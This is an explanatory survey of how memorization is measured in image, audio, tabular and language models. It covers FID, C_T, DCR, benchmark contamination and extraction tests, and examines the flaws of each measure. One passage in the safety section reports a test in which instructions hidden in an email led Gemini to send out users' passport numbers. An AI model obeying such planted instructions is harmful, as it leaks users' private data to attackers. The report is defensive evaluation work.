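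Some researchers now distrust FID on small datasets. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses it only as a secondary measure for this reason. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), a study of artificial embryo images, chose its models using both FID and a search for close matches in the training set. The search covered 50 random images for each model and setting and suggested no memorization. But if one image in a hundred were a copy, a sample of 50 would contain no copies about 60% of the time.

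### The dog-picture competition

The largest set of evidence on how FID and memorization are related in practice comes from a public Kaggle contest, which *On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes and analyses. Entrants received 20,579 photographs of dogs and had to build a model that generated new ones. Each submission was allowed nine hours of computing and no internet access. In two months, 924 teams made more than 11,000 submissions of 10,000 images each. The top five teams won $2,000 each.

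The organizers expected cheating by memorization, so they multiplied FID by a penalty to get the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID). For each generated image, they found the most similar training image and subtracted the cosine similarity of the two embeddings from 1. The average over all generated images is the memorization distance, *s*, which is low when the outputs are close to the training set. They divided FID by *s* if *s* was below a cutoff and otherwise left FID unchanged. For example, a submission with an FID of 10 and a memorization distance of 0.1, if that was below the cutoff, would have a MiFID of 100.

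Cheating was common and often ingenious. Some entrants cropped, blended or added noise to the training photographs. Others trained networks to map each code in a list to one photograph, or built a "memorization GAN" that looked like an ordinary GAN but was rigged to store the training set. These entries had some of the best FIDs, even on the final leaderboard, where the organizers used a different network and added dog pictures that entrants had not received. MiFID caught many but not all of the cheats, and it penalized some legitimate entries. The organizers had to read the code of the top 1,000 submissions and hear appeals. They recommend MiFID as a screening tool for contests and do not claim that it can replace FID in general.

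More troublingly, among the 500 legitimate models they examined, which were not designed to memorize anything, those with better FID scores produced outputs closer to the training photographs. The correlation was above 0.95 on both leaderboards.

In the contest, better FID scores went with outputs closer to the training photographs, but this correlation cannot show how much of the closeness was copying. A good model of dogs produces images that look like dogs, so its outputs should be closer to photographs of dogs than a bad model's smeared images are. Bai and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and answer that the correlation remained high among the top 100 submissions, where people could barely see any difference in quality. Their answer weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. The same network supplied the embeddings for both FID and the memorization distance, which may explain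 some of the agreement. The memorization distance also has no baseline, because it measures how close outputs are to training photographs but not how close a new, real photograph of a dog would have been.

### How near is too near

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) had already provided the missing baseline, which is how close fresh real examples come to the training data. A good model's outputs should be close to its training data, but no closer than those examples are. The paper's test, C_T, uses the training data, the model's outputs, and real examples held out from training.

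The tester finds the distance from each output to its nearest training item, and does the same for each held-out example. Then the tester pairs every output with every held-out example and counts the pairs in which the output is the farther of the two. If the outputs behave like fresh real data, this happens in about half the pairs. With *m* outputs, *n* held-out examples and a count of *U*, the standardized result is

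z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Chance would produce a value near 0, while a strongly negative value suggests copying and a strongly positive one suggests that the model fits the data poorly. A model can copy in one region of the embedding space and fit badly in another, and the two would cancel out. So C_T divides the space into regions, calculates *z* in each and takes a weighted average. In one model of handwritten digits, *z* was −8.5 in one region and +3.3 in another.

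C_T detects when outputs are generally too close to the training data, but rare copies barely change it. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are exact copies and the rest behave like fresh data, comparing them with 10,000 held-out examples in a single region gives a *z* of about −1.2, well within chance. If 10% are copies, *z* is about −12. A model that copies 1% of the time would therefore pass, although it would produce thousands of copies in a day of heavy use.

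Two later scores look at individual outputs. The share of authentic samples, proposed in 2022, counts an output as inauthentic if it is closer to its nearest training item than that item is to its own nearest neighbour in the training set. Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), from Jiralerspong and colleagues, tries to combine realism, variety and novelty in one number:

1. Embed all the images, and place a bell curve (a Gaussian) around each generated one. Together the curves form a map of where the model expects real images to be.
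2. Adjust the width of each curve separately so that the map gives the training images the highest possible probability. A curve that sits almost on top of a training image shrinks to a spike.
3. Measure how much probability the map gives to unseen test images. Spikes cover almost none of the space between training images, so a model that copies scores badly.

The final score is −(100/d) × log(probability of the test images) − C, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the embedding and *C* is a constant chosen so that a perfect model scores 0. The same Gaussians also provide a direct measure of memorization, which is the share that are "overfit", meaning they give the training images a higher probability than the test images.

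### Swapping in a test set

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, checked whether these scores measure memorization. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models and searched for copies by comparing pixels. On CIFAR-10, most of the 13 models they tested had copied some training pictures exactly. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on three larger collections. They then compared the automatic scores with the CIFAR-10 results.

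In the comparison, C_T moved in roughly the right direction with most embedding networks, but the other two scores were inconsistent. The researchers show pictures that one diffusion model copied, yet its C_T was +48.6 and its authentic share was 92%, both of which should mean that copying is not a concern.

Then they replaced the training set in the calculation with a test set. The models had never trained on these pictures, so a score that measured memorization should have changed to show none. C_T and the authentic share hardly changed, so their values were mostly due to something other than memorization. (The swap was not possible for the share of overfit Gaussians.) CIFAR-10 is known to have near-duplicates across its training and test sets, which makes the result slightly less clear, so a simulation without any such overlap is helpful.

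For that, they drew 1,000 training points from five clusters on a plane and scored several artificial "models" whose behaviour they knew exactly.

| Score | Suggests copying when | Fresh real data | Cluster centres only | Replayed training data | Clusters 4.5 times too wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic share | Low | 41% | 20% | 0% | 77% |
| C_T | Far below 0 | −0.23 | −16.14 | −25.26 | 18.42 |
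| Overfit Gaussians | High | 60% | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| Modified C_T | Far below 0 | 0.05 | −0.86 | −16.71 | 1.37 |

All the scores react to real copying, but they can also penalise models that have copied nothing. A perfect model, which draws fresh points from the true clusters, gets an authentic share of only 41%, worse than a model that smears the clusters far too wide, so this score penalises realistic output. C_T wrongly reports copying when a model outputs only the centre of each cluster, even though such a model has lost nearly all variety and copied nothing. Training points are dense at the centre of a cluster and sparse at its edges. Real examples extend to the edges, so the model's outputs lie nearer to training points than fresh data do, which C_T treats as copying.

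Stein and colleagues fixed this by swapping the roles of the training data and the outputs. Their modified C_T tests whether training items are closer to the model's outputs than unseen items are. Training and unseen items are both real examples from the same source, so a loss of variety in the outputs affects them equally, and only memorization should make one group closer. But even the modified score did not track the measured rate of copying well on CIFAR-10. They advised searching for copies directly and reporting the number found, although the search takes a lot of work and its settings need tuning by hand for each dataset.

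### Newer scores

*PALATE* (2025) still describes FID and related scores, including those that use newer networks, as generally ineffective at detecting memorization. It names FLD as the only known efficient score that covers realism, variety and novelty together. More recent work tends to report quality and copying separately instead of combining them in one score.

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), for example, pairs a Fréchet distance computed on test data with the *z* statistic behind C_T. In a simple demonstration, it compares one set of generated points that copies the training data with another that doesn't. Their Fréchet distances from the training data are almost identical, but their *z* values differ clearly. A low Fréchet distance from the training set therefore doesn't show whether a model is copying.

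*Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* (2026) uses a score that runs from about 0, for no detectable excess of outputs near the training data, to 1, for a model that outputs only training points. For every radius *r*, it takes the share of outputs within *r* of a training item, P_gen, and the share of real data within the same distance, P_true. It adds up the excess over all radii and divides by the largest excess possible:

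score = ∫ max(P_gen − P_true, 0) dr / ∫ (1 − P_true) dr

Suppose every unseen real example lies at distance 1 from its nearest training item. If 1% of a model's outputs are exact copies and the rest also lie at distance 1, the score is 0.01. It stays at 0.01 if the rest lie at distance 2, because the score counts only excess closeness to the training data. Bad outputs therefore can't cancel out the copies, which is an improvement on a single overall *z*. But if the model lost variety and all its outputs lay at distance 0.5, the score would be 0.5 with no copies at all. C_T has the same flaw with cluster centres. Computing the score also requires the true distribution or a large held-out set, and only the held-out set is available outside artificial experiments.

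### Music and speech

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) applies the FID formula to sound. *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025) reports that testers typically use embeddings from VGGish, a network that works on spectrograms, although a comparison found that embeddings from another network, CLAP, work better for music. Like FID, FAD can reward copying, since a music generator that replayed the recordings in the reference set would have an FAD of about 0.

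For music, this conclusion rests mainly on how the score is defined. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that few developers of music systems measure memorization, so there is little data on whether the systems with the best FAD also copy the most. Independent researchers have found that one family of audio generators memorizes more as the training set shrinks. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which presents a system that generates musical notation instead of sound, accepts that a model could have perfect quality scores while acting as a lookup table. It therefore separately measures how similar the system's melodies are to the training songs.

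Speech developers rely heavily on speaker similarity. A network trained to recognize voices turns the generated clip and a real recording of the intended speaker into embeddings, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two. Developers treat a higher score as better, which is reasonable when a customer wants a copy of their own voice. But the calculation is the same when the voice belongs to a narrator who never agreed to be copied. If the narrator's audiobooks were in the training data, a high score partly measures how much of that voice the weights retain.

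The score also covers only the voice the user asked for. If a user requests a new, invented voice, the system might produce one that the narrator's friends would recognize. Comparing the clip with a recording of the narrator would reveal this identity leakage, but nobody checking quality has a reason to do so. Exact replay is less of a worry here because developers also check that the system speaks the requested words, and an old recording would usually contain the wrong ones.

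Listener ratings can also reward copying. In the most common kind, people hear a clip and rate how natural it sounds from 1 to 5. A replayed recording of a real person sounds natural, and listeners seldom know what was in the training data. Human ratings of images have the same problem. Stein and colleagues paid more than 1,000 people to say whether images were real or generated, and scored each model by how often people were wrong. The real images came from the training set, so a model that replayed training images would have left people guessing and earned an error rate of about 50%, the best score available. The researchers designed the experiment to measure only realism, and searched for copies separately.

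### Perplexity and exam benchmarks

Perplexity, a basic quality score for language models, measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better and 1 is the minimum. Memorized text gets very close to the minimum. Perplexity is about 1.001 for the 50-token stretches of *Harry Potter* that Llama 3.1 70B recalls with a probability above 95%. By comparison, a passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.29 has a perplexity of about 3.4.

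Developers measure perplexity on text held out of training so that a model can't score well by memorizing the test text, but keeping that text out is difficult. News stories, song lyrics and popular books appear on many websites, so a page removed from the training data may still be there as a copy from another site. Averaging perplexity over a large collection can also hide passages that the model has memorized word for word, as it did with GPT-2.

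Most published comparisons of language models now use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, many of them taken from school and professional exams. If the questions or answers are in the training data, the benchmark is contaminated, and the score counts recall as skill. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 1,000-question exam without having seen them, but 200 of the questions were in its training data and it remembers all the answers. It will get those 200 right and 60% of the other 800, for a total of 68%, and the eight extra points can't be distinguished from better reasoning by looking at the score.

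Contamination is harder to define for tests of factual knowledge, because these tests are meant to measure what a model remembers. A model that learned the capital of Australia from an encyclopedia has the knowledge being tested, but a model that learned only that the answer to question 14 is C can give the same answer without that knowledge. To tell the two apart, testers can shuffle the answer options, rephrase the text or, in mathematics, change the numbers, and see whether the score drops. They can also search the training data for the questions, but a search for exact matches will miss translations and paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have access to the data.

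The cleanest check is to test the model on new questions, written after the training data were collected and matched to the old ones in subject, style and difficulty. If the model does worse on the new questions, the gap is an estimate of how much recall raised its score on the old ones. The questions must be closely matched because a harder set would produce a gap even without memorization. A small gap does not show that the model has memorized little, since it may have memorized whole novels that an exam would not test.

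## Why safety scores can miss copying

Developers use safety scores to help decide whether to release a model. Most of these scores rate whether an answer could do harm, regardless of where the answer came from. A chatbot that recites a cookbook chapter word for word scores as well as one that makes up a new recipe, because both answers are harmless.

### What release tests measure

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its models of that name, describes a typical set of tests, most of them about harmful answers. In one test, AI models tried to draw out answers that broke Google's content policies, and other models judged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Staff outside the development team also tested child safety, content policies and unfair bias, and their findings informed the release review.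 A separate programme tested for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping to build weapons or break into computers.

A copied passage fails none of these tests unless its content is harmful in itself. To recognize it as a copy, a judge would have to compare it with the training data, and a judge of harm has no reason to do so. (A few release tests do look for imitation, such as OpenAI's check that a speech model uses only approved voices.)

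Refusal rates miss copying for a similar reason. Testers want a model to refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones, so they also count needless refusals as a fault. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes few policy violations and few unjustified refusals. A request to continue a paragraph from a novel looks ordinary, so a model could lose marks for refusing it. Tests of general ability can also miss copying because they check only whether an answer is right, and recalled answers are often right.

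Many developers forbid models to reveal personal details. The policies in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covered identifying information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers, but the list in the Gemma 4 report has no such item. Even with such a rule, a rater who sees an email address in an answer can't tell whether it belongs to a real person or the model invented it.

A test can also measure a privacy risk without measuring memorization. Google tested whether an attacker could trick Gemini into sending out a user's secrets by hiding instructions in an email. The secrets were invented passport numbers that the testers placed in the conversation, and the most successful attack obtained 63.8% of them from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a serious weakness, but the numbers were in the model's input, so a developer could fix it completely without changing what the model has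 memorized about anyone.

### Training on harmless facts

In one experiment, a model's recall of personal data more than doubled while its refusal rate did not change. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, further trained three finished chat models on factual questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Here an answer earned full marks if it contained the correct fact. The 1,052 questions were mostly about obscure subjects, and none involved an email address.

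Before and after this training, the researchers tested how well the models recalled email addresses from Enron, an American company whose internal emails a federal regulator made public during an investigation. They matched names to addresses from the message headers and discarded any address that followed a standard pattern, such as first name, full stop, surname. They drew 200 real pairs from the rest and invented 100 employees with Enron addresses that appear nowhere in the emails. They then gave each model the names and asked for the addresses, using five wordings and up to ten attempts for each name, and counted only exact matches.

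A second test named nobody and simply asked the model to list any Enron addresses it knew.

| Model | Recall of the 200 real addresses | Real addresses listed when no name was given | Refusal rate when asked for a named person's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

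DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, went from 31 correct addresses to 74 after the extra training. Its refusal rate could not have revealed the change, because the model declined fewer than one request in eleven even before that training. For most names, it gave a wrong address. The extra training contained no addresses, so the model must have learned them earlier, and the extra training made it more likely to produce them.

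The results for the other two models are less clear. Their refusal rates fell by more than five percentage points, so some of the extra recall may come from refusing less often. The researchers also reported the saved version of each model with the highest recall, which inflates the "after" figures. That choice can't explain DeepSeek's 43 additional addresses, but the smallest model's rise from one address to ten is weaker evidence.

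None of the models produced the address of an invented employee. Zhang and Mireshghallah take this as a sign that the models were recalling addresses rather than making them up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the invented addresses combined part of a name with an arbitrary number, which nobody would guess. Some of the real addresses may still have been guessable, for example from a nickname. A model that had only become better at guessing Enron-style addresses would therefore have found more real ones and no invented ones. The test that named nobody gives better evidence, because about 82% of the addresses DeepSeek listed were genuine both before and after training, so it was not simply producing more guesses.

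The refusal rate in this study also differs from the one in a typical release report, which measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The researchers instead counted stock phrases such as "I cannot" in replies to requests for addresses. A refusal rate for dangerous requests seems even less likely to reflect changes in the recall of addresses, but the study didn't test this. Its check on general ability used only 60 exam questions, enough to reveal a large loss but not a small one.

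The study's main limit, which Zhang and Mireshghallah acknowledge, is that it covers only one kind of personal detail from one collection of English emails. The Enron emails are public and popular with researchers, so models' training data probably contains many copies of them. Recall of a detail that appeared once on an obscure website might respond differently. The study also cannot show that larger models are more prone to the effect, because the three models differ in design and training data as well as size.

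The paper's sample training question asks for a named person's birthday, so the description of the training questions as free of personal information also needs qualifying. Training a model to recall facts about people may prepare it especially well to recall their addresses, and questions about chemistry might have had less effect.

### What instruction training hides

A language model that has had only its initial training, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chatbot with instruction training, which uses example conversations to make helpful replies more likely. Safety training usually happens at the same stage. The chatbot is less likely than the base model to continue a passage from a book, even if its weights still hold the passage.

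The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, so making only the first token unlikely can hide the model's ability to reproduce the rest. Suppose a base model has a 90% chance of reproducing a page when given the opening line. Instruction training then teaches it to begin with a comment about the text instead, which lowers the probability of the page's next word from 95% to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, the chance of reproducing the page falls to about one in a thousand. But once the model has produced that word, the rest of the page is as likely as before.

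Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, both before and after instruction training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of several books each version reproduced. Coverage reached 92.0% for the base model, with unbroken stretches of up to 2,680 words, but was between 10.5% and 24.5% for the instruction-trained version. Two French novels showed the same pattern. Further training brought back much of the recall, so instruction training had not erased the books.

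The coverage figures should be treated with caution because this test counted any run of five matching words as a copy. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this is far too short, since a run such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any story by chance. Researchers normally require about 37 words (50 tokens). Cooper adds that the prompts may have revealed some of the books' wording. These criticisms mainly concern the study's headline results on other models, but the Llama comparison uses the same measure.

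Chance matches make the 92.0% figure unreliable as an estimate of how much of a book the model has memorized. The difference between the two versions is more reliable, because chance matches inflate the coverage of both. The study's runs of hundreds of words are better evidence still, and Cooper accepts that they are genuine copies. Cooper also accepts that further training can bring out text a model memorized earlier.

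A developer who tests only the chatbot could therefore see harmful answers and copied passages decline together and conclude that safety training had fixed both problems. That conclusion would be especially risky for an open model, because anyone can download the base version or train the chatbot further.

### Scoring privacy beside helpfulness and harmlessness

One response is to add a privacy score to the usual ones. Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tried this in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, using two very small models of 270 million and 2 billion parameters. They trained the models on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Each model trained for only 100 steps, on pairs sampled from a pool of 500 about helpfulness, 500 about harmlessness and, in some cases, another 269 to 1,076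 about privacy. In the privacy pairs, the better answer withheld an invented private identifier and the worse one revealed it.

Helpfulness hardly changed. As the number of privacy pairs grew, the share of test pairs in which the smaller model favoured the harmless answer fell from 46.1% to 42.7%. The larger model showed no steady decline. But every harmlessness result was below the 50% expected from random guessing, so both models are weak evidence of how privacy and safety trade off in a capable chatbot.

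To test privacy, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the identifiers, and the models trained on privacy pairs assigned lower probabilities. This does not show that the models forgot anything, because the comparison model had never seen the identifiers and the others had trained on pairs that discouraged some of those same strings. A fairer test would first let a model memorize some identifiers, then check whether training on different ones made it less likely to reveal the memorized ones.

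The researchers also ran a membership inference test on the larger model. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC fell from 0.804 without privacy pairs to about 0.6 with them, but the privacy pairs themselves pulled the figure down. For the model with the most privacy pairs, the AUC was 0.493 on those pairs but still 0.806 on helpfulness pairs and 0.813 on harmlessness pairs. The model was leaking as much as before about the other training pairs, although the samples in this breakdown were small.

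### Distance to the closest record

Some privacy scores are in wide use and still give false reassurance. Hospitals, banks and statistical agencies sometimes want to share data without exposing the people in it. They train a generative model on the real records and release artificial ones, known as synthetic data. To show that the release is safe, they often report the distance to closest record (DCR), which measures how near each synthetic record is to its nearest neighbour in the training data:

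DCR(*s*) = the smallest value of d(*s*, *t*) over all training records *t*

The distance d usually combines the differences in numerical entries, such as age, with a count of the categorical entries, such as occupation, that don't match. A DCR of 0 means the synthetic record is an exact copy. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) notes that people generally take a higher DCR to mean lower risk.

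As in the C_T test for images, the baseline is how close unseen real records are to the training data. A common rule compares the synthetic and unseen records at the 5th percentile of distance, which only the nearest 5% of records fall below. The synthetic data pass if their 5th percentile is at least as large as that of the unseen records.

This rule can pass a dataset that contains copies. Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 synthetic records, of which 40 are exact copies of real patients' records and 960 are unusually far from the training data. The 5th percentile is the 50th smallest distance, which belongs to one of the 960, so the dataset passes. Some testers also count exact matches, which would catch the 40 copies, but not if the generator had changed each patient's age by a year.

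A version of the score that averages over all records can hide a few people at high risk, as *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out. This version can also raise false alarms when the real records naturally lie close together. *ReMIA* (2026) uses another version, which counts how many training records are closer to the synthetic data than to unseen real data. A share well above 50% suggests a leak.

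Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) checked in *The DCR Delusion* whether the score agrees with membership inference. They tested three older kinds of generator on each of three datasets. For each of 100 unusual people in a dataset, they trained many generators, half with that person's record and half without it. They then ran an attack that used only the synthetic data to infer whether the record had been in the training data.

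In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed a strict version of the privacy test, which combined the DCR rule with a count of exact matches and another distance measure. Yet in most combinations the attack did noticeably better than guessing (an AUC of at least 0.6) for a substantial share of the people, and for some people its AUC was above 0.8. In the combination with the most failures, 12% of datasets failed the test, but the attack was just as successful on those that passed. The average DCR also showed no relation to the attack's success.

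Choosing unusual people might have exaggerated the problem, so the researchers repeated one experiment for all 1,000 people in a training set. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. The researchers also tested diffusion models, whose 20 synthetic datasets all passed the DCR test. For one of the two model types, an attack with access to the model itself identified more than 20% of the training records in every dataset without mistaking any of the 200 unseen records for training data.

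One record shows how the score can miss an obvious leak. In a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Generators trained on this person's record produced synthetic data containing that country in 92% of cases, and generators not trained on it never did. Anyone who saw the country in the synthetic data would know that the person was in the training data. But country is only one of 15 columns and barely affects the distance, and the synthetic records containing "Holland-Netherlands" were not the ones closest to the real person's record.

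These results show that DCR is a poor test of whether someone's record was in the training data. They are weaker evidence about copying itself, because "Holland-Netherlands" is a single entry, not a near-exact copy of a record. Yao and colleagues accept that DCR can detect the most blatant failures, such as a dataset made up mostly of copies. Their attacks also need resources that many attackers lack. The attacks on the older generators used similar real records and 1,000 trained models for each person. An organization that releases patient data can't assume that nobody will make the effort, but a high AUC does not mean that a casual reader could identify anyone.

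Practice is changing slowly. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) still reports a DCR ratio, but it also reports the share of near-duplicates and the results of two membership inference attacks. Its DCR ratio covers only numerical columns, so a unique value in a country column would not affect it.

### What developers report about memorization

Some developers do measure memorization directly when they release a language model. Google usually takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and compares its continuation with the other 50. The passage counts as exactly memorized if every token matches, and approximately memorized if the two differ by no more than 10%. *Gemini 2.5* reports less memorization than in earlier models, based on a sample of more than 700,000 documents tested this way.

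The Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 reports plot memorization rates on logarithmic charts without giving the numbers, so readers can see that memorization fell but can only estimate how much remains. In Gemma 3, approximate copies outnumbered exact ones by about 24 to 1, so a test that accepted only exact matches would have missed nearly all the copies. Neither report's section on memorization states whether the team tested the base model or the chatbot. The Llama comparison suggests this could make a large difference.

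Google also ran an automatic search for personal information in the memorized passages and found none for Gemini 2.5 or Gemma 3. The tool tends to flag too much, which makes this result more reassuring. But the search covered only personal details inside a 50-token copy, so it would not count an email address reproduced on its own, like those in the Enron study.

Tests can also miss copying because of how they sample the training data. A sample spread evenly over the data consists mostly of text that occurs once or a few times, which models seldom memorize. A few famous books hardly affect the measured rate, even if the model can recite them in full. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can influence the weights. The team tested about a million samples and detected no memorization, whereas every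 earlier Gemma model had shown some. If the samples were independent, the true rate for text of this kind is probably below three in a million, but the rate for heavily repeated text could be much higher.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, tests whether the models copy repeated passages. Its developers prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens from passages that appeared up to 128 times in their training data, then compared the next 500 tokens of output with the original. The overlap score averaged about 0.18 out of 1, the same as for unrelated books. This is a much harder test than Google's, and the unrelated books provide a baseline. But an average can still hide rare copies, because the score would rise only to about 0.19 if one passage in a hundred were copied perfectly.

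*Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 1.78 billion parameters trained on English and Danish data chosen to respect copyright and licences. Two independent audits found a negligible share of memorized responses, which the team interprets as low copyright risk under the conditions tested. For some Danish sources that the team could not share publicly, the model trained only on tasks derived from the documents, such as answering questions about encyclopedia articles. This left it less of the original text to memorize word for word.

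*Osler* (2026) comes closest to treating memorization as a safety score. Its developers trained medical decision models partly on hospital records and decided in advance not to release a model if the training raised the AUC of a membership inference test by more than 0.05. They tested only the records that the models had processed, about 15% of the collection, because including the rest would have diluted any signal. The 4-billion-parameter model passed with a rise of 0.025, and the 9-billion-parameter model passed narrowly with a rise of 0.047.

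The Osler team also gave the smaller model the openings of 300 hospital discharge notes and found no copied passages. The longest match was a single token, which is suspiciously short because discharge notes are full of stock phrases, and a model that writes them competently should match a few tokens by chance. The model may simply have been unable to write such notes, in which case the test could not have detected copying even if the weights held the records. The larger model has no component for producing text, so nobody can extract a note by prompting it, but its weights could still contain notes.

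Developers can also report less about memorization than they did for earlier models. The Gemma 3 report had a section on memorization, but the Gemma 4 report, published in July 2026, does not. Google DeepMind writes that it filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation and remove certain personal information, but it reports no measurement of whether this worked. The report includes scores for mathematics, coding, vision and speech, and a human preference ranking. Outsiders can test the models themselves because the weights are public, but they need to know what to look for. AIAL, a research group that grades developers' public summaries of their training data, gave Gemma 4's summary a C, mainly because it offers general descriptions where the template calls for detail.

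## Measuring how much text a model can reproduce

Anyone with a model's weights and some of its training text can measure how much of that text the model reproduces. The standard test, which Google uses in its release reports, is called discoverable extraction. Testers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage, and it has to produce the other 50. They usually use greedy decoding and count the passage as extracted only if every token matches. The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that the model reproduces exactly.

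The lengths of the opening and continuation are conventions, and they vary. Some testers split a passage into halves of 32 tokens, and others give the model an opening of several hundred. Shorter continuations are easier to match by chance. Testers should use the base model if they can, since instruction training can hide what a model has memorized. Because testers must already have the passage, the test measures what the model can reproduce, not what someone without the passage could learn from it.

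### Why one answer is not enough

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, so the test can only return yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) traces one failure token by token in Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. The model got the first 36 tokens of the continuation right. It ranked the next true token second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Given the correct token at that point, the model would have ranked every later true token first. The standard test scores this passage as not extracted, even though the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

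The test can also overstate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage. If the model gives each true token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, because the true token is always the most likely one. A chatbot that samples at random would practically never produce it, because the probability of sampling all 50 tokens is 0.6^50, or less than one in 100 billion.

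### The chance of a copy in repeated tries

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the generation probability, *p*. The tester can calculate *p* without generating any text, by running the whole 100-token passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the true tokens in the second half. The result depends on the sampling rule. Hayes and colleagues mainly used top-k sampling with k = 40, in which the model chooses among the 40 most likely tokens and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If any true token in the second half falls outside the top 40, *p* is zero.

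If each try is independent, the chance that none of *n* tries produces a copy is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one copy in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chosen level of certainty *c*, the tester needs at least log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) tries.

| Probability of each true token | *p* for 50 tokens | Average tries per copy | Tries for a 95% chance of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 3 | 7 |
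| 0.90 | 0.005 | 194 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Lowering each token's probability from 0.98 to 0.90 thus raises the number of tries needed more than eightyfold. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and copies appeared about as often as the formula predicted.

They then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With enough tries, the rate rose to a maximum of 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. (How high a probability must be to prove memorization is a matter for the threshold.)

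With few tries, however, the greedy rate overstates the risk. If a passage counts as extracted only when the tries have at least a 50% chance of producing a copy, the smaller model needed more than 17 tries per passage to match its greedy rate of 1.3%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries when the researchers required the same probability of a copy for both models.

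Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, propose a finer measure than whether greedy decoding reproduces a text. They count the tokens in the continuation that are not the model's first choice when it has the true text up to that point. A count of 0 means that greedy decoding would reproduce the whole continuation, and a count of 1 means that it would need one correction. They describe about 90% of training data as partially memorized. That label is generous because their continuations were only ten tokens long, and a fluent model can guess several of any ten tokens in ordinary prose. The average count falls as Pythia models get larger, but this could reflect better guessing as well as more memorization.

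The prompt also affects how much text a model reproduces. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025) found in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* that longer openings extract more text overall, but that some passages come out only with a shorter opening, a smaller model or an earlier saved version of the model. When they counted a passage as extracted if any of several setups worked, the extraction rate roughly doubled. A test with one setup therefore misses some memorized text. A tester who combines setups has to give the matched controls the same number of attempts, because each extra attempt could produce a match by chance.

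### Copies with a few words changed

Exact matching misses text that a model reproduces with small changes. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B continued the Wikipedia article on a Japanese handball player almost word for word, but put him at the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games. The standard test counts this as a failure to reproduce the text.

Near-exact tests usually rely on edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Counting the positions where two texts differ would be misleading if the model left out an early word, because every later word would be out of place. A common tolerance is 10%, or five edits in a 50-token passage, which the handball continuation just meets.

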